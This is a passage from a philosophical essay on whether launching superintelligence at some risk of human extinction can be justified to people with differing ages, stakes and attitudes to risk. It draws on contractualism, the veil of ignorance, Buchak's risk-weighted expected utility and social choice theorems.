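Scanlon limits individual refusals by requiring objections to rest on generic reasons, which are reasons that anyone would have in a certain kind of position. Examples are reasons to avoid bodily injury and to keep control over one's own body. Aims and preferences peculiar to one person do not count.

In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, officials can either warn the public about a danger or deal with it in secret. More people will be harmed if the officials warn the public, including a woman so curious that the warning will only tempt her to go and look. She would be safer with secrecy, but contractualists answer that her curiosity is not a generic reason. People in general have reason to want information about the risks they run and control over them, so the officials should warn them.

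Age and terminal illness easily pass this test. Anyone who is 85 or has a year to live has reason to care how soon a cure arrives, whatever her tastes. Ada's objection to delay is therefore generic, as is Ben's objection to an early launch. If age and illness count, a single standpoint cannot represent everyone, and the contract argument has to include several standpoints with conflicting interests.

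Caution is a harder case. A contractualist could say that Cleo's curvature of 0.9 is part of her psychology, like the other woman's curiosity, and that we should ask what a typical 20-year-old has reason to want. But a typical 20-year-old must have some attitude to risk, or she could not choose between a gamble and a safe life. If the contractualist assumes she is risk-neutral, she is unlike most participants in the German lottery experiment. If he assumes she has normal caution, he needs to know what is normal when the risk is death for everybody, and the surveys do not show this. If Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk is correct, strong caution is normal and Ben is unusual.

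Dismissing a considered attitude because it is uncommon is also somewhat disrespectful. In a much-discussed example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives beneath a flight path and wants none of the benefits of flying. Debris from an aeroplane falls on him and kills him. Jeb could have objected even beforehand, since flying gave him a risk and nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls his rejection of modern life considered and, on its face, reasonable. It suggests that contractualists, rather than calling him eccentric, should point out that he benefits from a society in which everyone can pursue their own goals, including those that put others at a small risk.

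Some people are in Jeb's position with respect to AI, such as those who told pollsters they did not want to live forever even in perfect health. The encyclopedia's answer to Jeb works less well for them. The freedom he shares is worth having partly because the risks it allows are tiny, and a 10% risk of extinction is not tiny. Extinction would also end the free society that is supposed to compensate him.

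Appealing to generic reasons may even help the objectors. If people in general have reason to want control over the risks they run, then Ada and Ben, as well as Cleo, have reason to object to anyone who launches superintelligence without asking, however they feel about the odds.

### Hiding caution behind the veil

Cleo's objection would not arise behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which also hides from the parties how averse to risk they are. None of them can hold out for a rule that suits the cautious or the bold, because none of them knows which she is.

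It clearly makes sense to hide some facts from the parties, such as their wealth, because a person's wealth gives others no reason to accept his view. But people need an attitude to risk to value a gamble, and knowing that they have no money doesn't give them one. If the parties forget their own attitudes, the theorist has to supply one before they can choose.

Much then depends on the theorist, as the choice about AI shows. Suppose the parties know that they will turn out to be Ada, Ben or Cleo, and that the risk is 10%. With Cleo's loss measured as 25 years, Harsanyi's chooser favours a launch by a wide margin. Rawls's parties try to make the worst position as good as possible, but it is unclear whether that means the worst prospect or the worst final outcome. If they compare prospects, the worst without AI is Ada's 6 years and the worst with AI is Cleo's gamble, which is worth 35 years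 to her, so they launch. If they compare final outcomes, the worst with AI is immediate death, which is worse than 6 years, so they refuse at any risk above zero.

So the veil removes the disagreement between Ben and Cleo, but theorists disagree about how people behind it should choose. Weithman disputes the version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption that Buchak uses in her rule for societies. Rawls adopted his cautious rule partly because the parties have no good basis for assigning probabilities. He was also designing the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and its system of property. It is unclear whether he would have used the same device for a single gamble whose odds people can at least try to estimate.

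A defender of the veil could say that a person's attitude to risk, like her talents or her parents' wealth, is an accident that should not affect what others owe her. This is plausible if Cleo's caution is a kind of panic she would rather be rid of, but less so if she has thought about it and values the security of an ordinary life over the chance of an extraordinary one. Her caution is then part of her idea of a good life. Rawls hides people's ideas of a good life too, but he does so to find institutions under which they can all pursue different ones, and a launch that might kill everyone does not leave Cleo free to pursue hers.

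The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position replies to Dworkin that an agreement behind the veil is meant to help people see what their own moral convictions commit them to, not to bind them. This is a good answer if they already hold the convictions built into the veil. But Cleo is committed to the result only if she already believes that her dislike of gambling should carry no weight when others decide whether to gamble with her life. That is the point in dispute, so using the veil assumes an answer to it. Most people already accept the corresponding assumption about wealth and talent.

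### Compensation when nobody survives

In everyday life, we often compensate people who are harmed by risks they never accepted. Endörfer asks what we owe Jeb if he loses an arm to the debris. Suppose that ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we can expect about ten injuries. We could pay each injured person $500,000, which we assume is enough to make up for the injury. Or we could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and nothing more.

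Before the fact, 50 cents paid in advance is worth the same to a risk-neutral person as $500,000 paid only if he is injured, and a slightly larger advance payment would be worth more. A contractualist who judges before the fact therefore has no ground for insisting on the $500,000. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that his 50 cents settled the matter. He concludes that we should judge after the fact and allow the risk only if victims are compensated. With enough compensation, the victim no longer has the strongest objection, and flights can continue.

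This solution does not work for extinction. Endörfer accepts that no payment makes up for death, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The callousness objection would not apply either, since there would be no maimed survivor for others to neglect. Compensation after the fact makes sense only for AI harms that leave people alive, such as lost jobs or a takeover with survivors whom someone can still help.

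Companies could pay everyone in advance, but at Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death, paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Using a lower value of life in poorer countries would reduce the total, but poor people would then be paid less to face the same risk.

The remaining option is to promise people a share of the gains if all goes well. This would help someone whose income and lifespan would otherwise stay the same, because her cut-off would no longer be zero. It would do much less for a cautious person who would share in the gains anyway, since in Jones's model even infinite consumption raises her cut-off only slightly. And unlike a town offered money to host a waste site, people could not refuse the deal.

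Precautions matter more than payments when the harm is irreversible. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Ada, Ben and Cleo can therefore all object to a company that skips safety work that costs money but causes no delay. Their interests diverge again when more safety requires delay, because Ada may not live to receive the delayed benefit.

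Endörfer also thinks that some conduct is wrong however much its victims gain from it. He imagines someone who points a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at other people's legs, pulls the trigger once, and fully compensates anyone he wounds. Contractualists of both kinds would reject a principle that allowed this, because people have reason to object to treatment that is unfair or threatens their autonomy. Endörfer quotes Peter Railton's worry that compensation might become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

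The objection can be made even if the gamble succeeds. Suikkanen argues that people can complain about having lived under a serious risk even if it never harmed them, as a man can when someone plays Russian roulette on him and the gun does not fire. Cleo could make this complaint even if a launch at a 10% risk succeeded and she had a century of life ahead of her. Ada wanted the launch, so she could not complain that the odds were bad for her, but she could complain that nobody consulted her.

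## Choosing for others whose attitude to risk is unknown

Nobody can consult eight billion people before launching a superintelligence, and surveys cannot yet show how cautious each of them is. Doctors and guardians face a smaller version of this problem whenever they must take or refuse a risk for someone whose attitude to risk they do not know. Lara Buchak, whose decision theory treats caution as rational, has proposed that in such cases the person choosing should assume the other is about as cautious as a reasonable person can be.

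### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines someone who can keep a dull, safe job or join a start-up. The job is worth 4 units of utility to her. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (worth 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). One way to value the start-up is to begin with its worst outcome and add the possible gains. She is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of 1 on top of that. Multiplying each gain by its chance and adding the results to the guaranteed 1 gives 4.01. This is the start-up's ordinary expected utility, which makes it very slightly better than the job.

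Buchak lets the person decide how much a gain should count when it comes only in some cases. A risk function, *r*, turns the probability of each gain into a weight. If the possible outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pₖ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the *k*th. A certain gain gets full weight, an impossible one gets none, and a likelier gain never gets less weight than an unlikelier one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 0.64 and a 30% chance as 0.09. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, and she keeps her job. If *r* is the square root of *p*, the start-up is worth 4.88, and she leaves. People with these three risk functions can agree completely about how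 good each outcome is and how likely it is. They disagree about how far a better best case makes up for a worse worst case, and Buchak thinks that rationality does not settle that question.

Bostrom's curvature explains caution by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, whereas a person with a squared risk function can value every year equally and still be cautious. Buchak's theory can also describe the choices most people make in Allais's experiment, which no value of γ can. If $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, squaring the probabilities leads her to take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

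Suppose again that success adds 20 years to everyone's life, that failure kills everyone at once, and that all years count equally. With a risk of catastrophe *x*, a launch is worth r(1 − *x*) times the years a person would have after a success. Success would give Ben 80 years instead of 60, so he favours a launch if r(1 − *x*) is above 0.75. If he is risk-neutral, his cut-off is 25%. If he squares the probabilities, 1 − *x* must be above 0.866, so his cut-off is 13%. Success would give Ada 26 years instead of 6, and squaring the probabilities lowers her cut-off from 77% to 52%.

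### A cautious default

Buchak introduces her rule with the example of an acquaintance who has moderate shoulder pain, which as far as you can tell is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should be cautious and choose ice for him. If you chose heat, people could criticise you even if he did have a spasm and would have chosen heat himself. However, you should use heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely.

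If you are buying someone ice cream and do not know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, you can pick either, and learning that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate. But if you are deciding whether to give him a risky heat treatment, Buchak argues, learning that most people would take the risk is not a good enough reason to go ahead if you know that a sizable minority would refuse. She therefore proposes that when you choose for another person, you should use his own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. If she is right, you cannot assume that a stranger would accept a 5% risk of extinction just because a poll shows that nine in ten people would.

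Her reason is that a person who ends up badly off is owed a stronger justification than one who ends up fairly well off. Telling someone in agony from the heat that "it might have been a spasm" is a poor justification. But someone left in moderate pain by the ice is owed a justification too, so the rule does not depend only on the worst case.

"Reasonable" excludes some attitudes that are consistent. A person who never leaves home because she might have a car accident is consistent, but Buchak thinks that she gives too much weight to the worst case. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's rough estimate that one may reasonably care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. At that limit, r(0.5) is 1/6. If r is a power function, like the squared one, it is roughly *p* to the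 power 2.6. The table compares the resulting cut-offs, with all years counting equally.

| Risk function | Ben, 20 extra years | Ada, 20 extra years | Ben, 1,400 years | Ada, 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 25% | 77% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Probabilities squared | 13% | 52% | 79% | 93% |
| Near the limit of reasonable caution | 11% | 43% | 70% | 88% |

The default is less cautious than it sounds. Near Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, a person who counts all years equally would accept a 24% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Cleo, whose curvature is 0.9, would accept only about 7%. For a risk function alone to produce her answer, she would have to care about the worse half of the outcomes about 1,000 times as much as the better half, which is far outside Buchak's limit. A defender of Buchak's theory can say that Cleo's caution comes from her values,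 because extra years are worth less and less to her. But the rule provides no default for values, just as it provides none for which ice cream to buy someone. A planner who assumed the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk and counted all years equally would launch at risks that Cleo would refuse.

### Rival answers

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma sorts answers to Buchak's problem into three groups. On a permissive view, someone choosing for another person may use any rational attitude to risk, including their own. On a second view, morality requires one particular attitude, such as neutrality or great caution, whatever the other person's is. On a deferential view, the chooser must use the other person's attitude if they can find it out. Buchak's rule is deferential when that attitude is known and requires caution otherwise.

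Thoma's example is a choice between a treatment that is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years and one that has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient prefers it. To a patient who squares the probability of the better outcome, it is as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain. A doctor who knows this and defers to her should choose the first treatment. Luc Bovens thinks that a doctor may reasonably be more cautious than the patient would be, because he would feel responsible for a terrible outcome. Thoma replies that if the doctor may choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why he may be more cautious than the patient but not less.

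People do not follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to the choices they made on others' behalf. In some settings they took more risk for others than for themselves, and in other settings they took less.

Thoma argues that whether to defer to Cleo depends on whether her attitude to risk is just a way of pursuing her ends. If it is, like a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, a planner who overrode it and succeeded would have given Cleo everything she wanted. But if she values security for its own sake, an unwanted gamble deprives her of something even if she wins it. Buchak treats risk attitudes as ways of pursuing ends, which makes her demand for deference harder to defend. She could answer that they are more like resolutions than habits, and that overriding a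 person's considered resolutions is disrespectful. Thoma is not sure this is enough, because a cautious person may not mind if someone acting for her is more daring.

Thoma also finds that Buchak does not explain why a complaint of too much risk should count for more than a complaint of too much caution. In the shoulder case, the asymmetry seems harmless because ice leaves the man no worse off than he was. Ada has no such option, since without AI she can expect to die in about six years. The rule partly allows for this by taking account of her stakes, which gives her a cut-off of 43% even near the limit of caution. Thoma also cites the philosopher Lisa Hecht's argument that one may take bold risks for people in desperate circumstances if the gamble might lift them to a minimally decent life. For someone who is terminally ill or very poor, this might justify more risk than the default allows.

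### A crowd with known attitudes

A shared risk is harder to handle once we know people's attitudes to risk, because those attitudes can conflict. Suppose success adds 20 years, the risk is 20%, and we know that Ben is risk-neutral while Cleo squares probabilities. Cleo's caution now comes from her risk function, and she values years as Ben does. Ben would accept a risk of up to 25% and Cleo only up to 13%, so he would launch and she would not, and we cannot defer to both. If we knew neither person's attitude to risk, we would apply the cautious default to both and refuse on their behalf.

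Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers using a single risk function for the whole group, which combines its members' attitudes and gives extra weight to the more cautious. Averaging Ben's and Cleo's functions equally gives the pair a cut-off of 18%. Counting Cleo's three times as heavily lowers it to 15%, which is still above her own cut-off. Like Scharding's average, this method sets a cut-off below what the boldest deciders would choose but above what the most cautious people would accept.

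In one of Pettigrew's examples, the leader of a group of hikers must decide in bad weather whether to climb on for a great view or turn back. The hikers are roped together, the leader cannot consult the others, and a few of them are known to be cautious enough to prefer turning back. Most people would probably say that the leader should turn back, and Pettigrew's explanation is that the cautious hikers should get extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, call this extra weight unprincipled. They suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case more naturally. Such a duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if he does not know her general attitude to risk. They do not claim that the duty exists, only that it fits people's intuitions better.

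Because the hikers are roped together, none of them can turn back alone, which makes this a better model of AI risk than the shoulder example. But in this example turning back is safe for everyone. Suppose instead that one hiker is gravely ill and the only doctor is on the far side of the summit. The leader would then expose somebody to serious harm whatever he did, so the duty would no longer determine what he should do. Ada is in the ill hiker's position. A defender of the duty could distinguish between killing Ben and failing to save Ada, as Scanlon might, but that distinction has nothing to do with anyone's attitude to risk.

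Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention a more even-handed alternative, which ranks one option above another only if it is better on every reasonable attitude to risk. For Ben, who stands to gain 20 extra years, this rule favours a launch at risks below about 11%. Between 11% and 25% it ranks neither option higher, because reasonable people with his stakes would disagree.

### Does caution favour extinction?

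In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak applies her rule to future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody can know. She argues for giving more weight to the worse possible consequences of a climate policy without ignoring the costs of precaution. Pettigrew argues that the same caution, combined with some popular assumptions about the value of the future, could favour ending the human race.

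His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future for humanity. In his simplified model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness, a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery as bad as the happiness is good, and a 1 in 100 chance of going extinct within a century. The remaining possibilities are middling. A donation that reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 raises expected value by the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life. A donation to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity lowers expected value by about as much.

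Squaring the probabilities reverses this ranking. The happy future now gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion and the miserable one about 2 in 10 million, so the miserable future has about 2,000 times the weight despite being a hundred times less likely. The charity that works for extinction therefore ranks higher. Pettigrew thinks many readers will take this to refute the assumptions about value, but he remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

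Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not support Pettigrew's way of applying caution to a group. A planner can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then be cautious about the total, or work out how good the gamble is for each person, given that person's own attitude to risk, and then combine the results. These methods can give different answers even if everyone has the same attitude. Mogensen describes two people who both prefer one lottery to another, although in every draw both lotteries give out the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. A planner who looks at totals is indifferent between the lotteries. Mogensen thinks this planner could not justify choosing the one both people like less, and that anyone moved by respect for their attitudes must therefore consider each person's prospects.

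Pettigrew answers that only the planner's choice of risk function has to be justifiable to people, while a theory of the good determines how to value outcomes. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive, since the planner would still disregard what both people want for themselves.

The rule is very hard to apply to the distant future because it depends on each person's prospects. Someone who will exist in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we cannot say how good the gamble is for her. Mogensen suggests limiting the rule to people who are certain to exist, which he admits would make it largely irrelevant to the long run.

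Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can affect which attitudes future people have. Suppose that if you have a child in your turbulent twenties, the child will grow up cautious and face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life. If you wait until your settled thirties, you will have a different child, who will like risk and have a reliably satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours the gamble, so if you defer to whichever child you have, you will have chosen wrongly either way. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that extinction is the best way to prevent misery, since one could work directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. Voluntary extinction would need nearly everyone's cooperation, and violent or reckless routes could themselves lead to misery. One of their examples is rushing towards advanced AI, which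 might disempower humanity without destroying it.

Most of these difficulties disappear for people now alive, because each has definite prospects and a launch does not change who they are. In an all-or-nothing catastrophe, everyone's worst outcome also comes at the same time, so if a planner gives everyone the same cautious attitude, it makes no difference whether she applies it to the total or to each person's prospects before adding them up. Caution also does not push living people towards extinction when the alternative is an ordinary life that they want to keep. It lowers the risk that Ben would accept, and lowers it further if a failed launch could leave him alive and miserable. If the probability of avoiding that worst outcome is squared, a 1% chance of it gets a weight of about 2%.

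But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most basic objection still applies. If other people's risk attitudes do not reflect their interests, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to follow those attitudes except when acting as someone's legal proxy or elected representative. A company head is neither, so on their view he has no special duty to adopt Cleo's attitude. But he also lacks the role that would entitle him to accept a gamble in her name. A government comes closer to having that role, though no government represents everyone superintelligence would affect.

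### Caution behind the veil

Buchak also uses the rule to revise Harsanyi's thought experiment. Her chooser, like his, has an equal chance of being anyone, but maximises risk-weighted expected utility with the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Everyone behind the veil has that attitude, so they all agree. They give more weight to the interests of the worse off than Harsanyi would, while Rawls's parties would consider only the worst position.

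Experiments give this some support. In a health care study that Buchak cites, people gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, though most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. She can explain the difference, because her rule requires great caution when choosing for others but lets people take risks for themselves.

She offers two ways to justify the resulting policy to a citizen. One is to tell him "you yourself would have chosen this policy", meaning that he would have chosen it without knowing who he was or what his actual attitude to risk was. This appeals to hypothetical consent and assumes that the imagined chooser is cautious. The other is to tell him that the policy adjudicates fairly between people's competing claims and gives special consideration to the less advantaged. This justification does not depend on what he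 would have chosen.

Buchak's argument concerns distributions that are certain to come about. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what happens when the policies are risky, as a launch would be. The chooser then does not know who she is or how things will turn out, and Nebel argues that she should treat every combination of person and outcome as a possibility for herself. In one of his examples, Cat and Dan face a choice between two policies whose results depend on something like a coin toss. The numbers are levels of welfare, and everyone squares probabilities.

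| | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan | Worth to the veiled chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Policy 2 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Cat and Dan both prefer Policy 1, but the person choosing on their behalf prefers Policy 2, so she could hardly tell either of them that they would have chosen it. In other examples, she picks a policy that gives a worse distribution however the coin lands. Two other ways of extending Buchak's theory to risky policies each avoid one of these faults but not the other, and general theorems show that it is hard to avoid both.

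The AI gamble raises a milder version of the problem. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo all square probabilities and value years equally, and that success adds 20 years. Ada would accept a risk of up to 52%, and Ben and Cleo up to 13%. A veiled chooser with the same attitude and an equal chance of being each of them would accept up to 23%. At a risk of 20%, she would launch although two of the three would refuse. She is as cautious as they are, but she also fears turning out to be Ada, who stands to gain the most from the launch. With squared probabilities, the chooser never launches when all three would refuse, so Nebel's unanimity problem does not arise here, but her caution does not ensure that she chooses as each of them would.

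Weithman objects to the assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone. To use it, they must know how many people would end up in each social position under every principle they consider, and Weithman doubts that this information is available for some principles. He adds that people choosing the most basic principles of a society shouldn't have it anyway, because their choice must express more demanding moral ideals than impartiality. For superintelligence, the number of 20-year-olds and 85-year-olds is well known, but nobody knows how many people would share in the benefits. Weithman allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions than the design of a whole society. A defender of the method could say that whether to launch superintelligence is one of these narrower questions, though a successful launch might reshape society's institutions more than any constitution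 has.

### Consent or a substitute for it

When we know a person's attitude to risk, choosing as he would choose is close to Dworkin's transfusion case, since both rely on a belief about that particular person. Buchak leaves open whether knowing his preference is enough to permit a risky choice or whether he must also consent. The question is pressing for shared risks from AI, because a company could learn from a survey that Ben would take a 20% risk, even though it had never asked his permission. In a July 2026 talk on choosing for others, Buchak (2026) connected the problem, for both known and unknown attitudes, with distributing benefits and burdens across people. That makes the rule look more like a principle of fairness than a theory of agreement.

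When we do not know a person's attitude to risk, Buchak's rule is to choose for him using a cautious default instead of asking what he would have consented to. She does not assume that most people are this cautious, or that they should be. If you refuse a gamble for a stranger on these grounds, you are admitting that you do not know whether he would have accepted it, not claiming that he would have refused.

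The default can still help a defender of the argument from consent. If a risk is low enough for the most cautious reasonable person with Ben's stakes and values, it is low enough for every reasonable person who shares them. With 20 extra years at stake, a 10% risk meets this standard, and the defender does not need to know anyone's attitude to risk. This argument is better than appealing to an average person, who may be much bolder than many of the people he represents. But the defender still has to know people's stakes and values. Someone who expects no benefit from AI has good reason to refuse a 10% risk, however bold she is. So does Cleo, if she is cautious because the extra years are worth little to her.

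## Formal theorems: combining different risk attitudes in one choice

A planner cannot defer to both Ben and Cleo when they disagree, but deferring looks much easier when they agree. Under the unanimity principle (ex ante Pareto in the literature), society should prefer one risky option to another if everyone affected does. Defenders of hypothetical consent have something close to this in mind, especially Cibinel (2024), whose version in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* covers only people who share the same evidence, know what is good for them and have reasonable attitudes to risk. Yet several theorems show that a planner who always follows such agreements must give up something else that seems almost as hard to deny.

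### Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

Two years after his 1953 argument, Harsanyi reached a similar formula without the impartial chooser. He assumed that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. He proved that there must then be weights a₁ to aₙ such that society ranks any policy *p* by

W(*p*) = a₁ × U₁(*p*) + a₂ × U₂(*p*) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(*p*),

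where Uᵢ(*p*) is again the utility that person *i* can expect under the policy.

If society is indifferent between two policies whenever everyone is, the value it puts on a policy can depend only on people's expected utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two policies. Anyone who follows expected utility theory values the toss at the average of the two policies' values, and society must do the same. Society can do this for every pair of policies only if it values each one at a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

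Harsanyi allowed people to be as cautious or as bold as they like about years or money, provided they follow expected utility theory. That condition excludes people who weight probabilities as Buchak's theory allows. The curvature of Cleo's utility function represents her caution. But Harsanyi also took a person's utility to measure her welfare. On that reading, everyone is risk-neutral about welfare, and Cleo refuses a chance of more years only because extra years would add little to her welfare.

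The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi was not entitled to this assumption. If welfare can be measured without looking at gambles, a person's utility reflects both how well off she is and how she feels about risk. Cibinel supports them with an example. You know that someone is in pain, but not how much. Either she likes risk and is in more pain, or she dislikes risk and is in less. If you care only about her welfare, you should hope she is in less pain, whatever her attitude to risk. Cibinel grants that this doesn't refute Harsanyi, who could reply that we have no clear idea of amounts of welfare apart from choices under risk. But it is a good reason to keep welfare and risk attitudes separate, as the theorems below do.

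### Agreeing on an option that turns out worse

Suppose a fair coin determines how much welfare Ben and Cleo get from each of two options. Ben is risk-neutral. Cleo has her usual curvature of 0.9, so an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only about 0.01 to her.

| | Heads: Ben, Cleo | Tails: Ben, Cleo | Worth to Ben | Worth to Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10, 4 | 0, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Option Y | 4.5, 10 | 4.5, 0 | 4.5 | 0.01 |

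Ben and Cleo both prefer X. But if we ignore who gets what, Y gives the better set of results however the coin lands. On heads, X gives one person 10 and the other 4, while Y gives one person 10 and the other 4.5. On tails, X gives 4 and 0, while Y gives 4.5 and 0. A planner who respects Ben and Cleo's unanimous preference therefore chooses an option that she knows will turn out worse.

Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) centres on this kind of conflict. As Cibinel (2022) describes the dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, it seems that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than an alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse. Blessenohl derives a contradiction from four assumptions, so we must reject at least one of them: society follows unanimous preferences; an option with a better result in every possible state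 is better (statewise dominance); swapping who gets which level of welfare leaves a result equally good (anonymity); and reasonable people can differ in their attitudes to risk.

| Assumption given up | Choice for Ben and Cleo | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Y | Both get the option they like less |
| Dominance | X | The planner picks what she knows will turn out worse |
| Anonymity | X | Whose welfare it is makes a difference, even among results that involve no risk |
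| Reasonable people can differ about risk | Y, if everyone ought to be neutral | The planner must treat Cleo's caution as a mistake |

The last row gives Y because a risk-neutral Cleo would value the coin toss at 5, and Y would then have the higher total, 9.5 against 9. A defender of hypothetical consent can hardly give up unanimity, since that would mean that agreement among all informed and rational people does not settle what to do. Treating Cleo's caution as a mistake would mean seeking the agreement of a risk-neutral person in her place. The remaining options are to give up dominance or anonymity, and both have serious drawbacks.

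### The conflict without disagreement

The clash arises even if Ben and Cleo have the same attitude to risk. Cibinel imagines two patients with the same moderate illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and do nothing for the other. Another is certain to make both half better. If both patients like risk, they prefer the first medicine. A planner who follows their preferences, and who thinks it makes no difference which patient recovers, has to conclude that one full cure is better than two half cures. If both dislike risk, she has to conclude the opposite. Each result gives the patients the same welfare in both cases, so their attitudes to risk must affect which result is better.

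This contradicts welfarism, the view that one can compare outcomes by looking only at how well off people are. According to Cibinel, Mogensen takes the related theorems to show that respecting people's risk preferences does not fit with judging acts by their consequences at all. Cibinel thinks one can still judge acts by their consequences, as long as welfare isn't the only thing that makes a consequence good or bad.

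Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a problem that arises earlier, in measuring how well off a single person is. They want to respect each person's preferences between gambles, accept dominance, and ignore attitudes to risk when there is no risk. These three requirements conflict. To see why, suppose Ben and Cleo can each choose between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing.

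If Ben and Cleo both have the toss, they both end up with 10 on heads and nothing on tails. They are equally well off either way, so by dominance they are equally well off before the coin lands. They are also equally well off if each has a sure 4. But Ben prefers the toss to the 4, so he is better off with the toss, and Cleo prefers the 4, so she is better off with the 4. It follows that Ben with the toss is better off than Cleo with the toss, which contradicts the conclusion from dominance. The same argument applies to one person whose attitude to risk nobody knows yet. Fleurbaey and Zuber came to the problem by asking how to provide for future generations with unknown preferences.

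Fleurbaey and Zuber find that giving up dominance leaves only one kind of method, which replaces each gamble with the sure amount that the person finds equally good. This has odd results. Suppose one coin toss gives Cleo 10 and Ben 9 on heads, and Cleo 1 and Ben 0 on tails. Cleo always gets more, but the method counts her as worse off because her gamble is worth about 3.4 to her and Ben's is worth 4.5 to him. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that repeated assessments over a lifetime are likely to contradict one another.

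In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, the economist Takashi Hayashi (2020) asks whether a society can be more or less averse to risk, for instance when it chooses a policy on pandemics. He assumes that individuals and society all follow expected utility theory. He requires that society respect unanimity, and that it become more risk-averse when all its members do. The only rules that meet both requirements make one person a kind of dictator. As long as people's preferences between sure results stay the same, society must rank gambles exactly as that person does, even if everyone's attitude to risk changes.

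An example shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose society must choose between a sure option that gives one person 9 and another 1, and a coin toss that gives them either 4 each or 5 each. If both people are risk-neutral and society adds up their utilities, it takes the sure option, which totals 10 against an average of 9 for the toss. Now suppose both become more cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of what they get. The sure option scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the toss averages about 4.24, so society takes the gamble. Its members' caution has made it dislike inequality, and the sure option is unequal. Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the dictator. Society can let people's risk attitudes affect its ranking of sure results, so that more cautious members sometimes lead it to take more risk. Or it can stop treating risk attitudes as a matter of taste for which each person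 is responsible, which weakens the case for following unanimous preferences.

Hayashi's dictator is an unwelcome version of the representative person for the argument from consent, because the dictator is one actual member of society and only that member's prospects count.

### Three repairs

One can keep Harsanyi's formula but reject his interpretation of it. On what Cibinel calls the Risk-Priority View, society still adds up utilities, but a person's utility is her welfare transformed by her attitude to risk. Suppose we scale utilities so that, for both Ben and Cleo, 10 units of welfare count as 10 and 0 units count as 0. Because Cleo's utility function is curved, 4 units count as 4 for Ben and about 9.1 for Cleo. On heads, X scores 19.1 and Y scores 14.5. On tails, X scores 9.1 and Y scores 4.5. X is now better either way, so the planner can follow their agreement without choosing an option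 that turns out worse.

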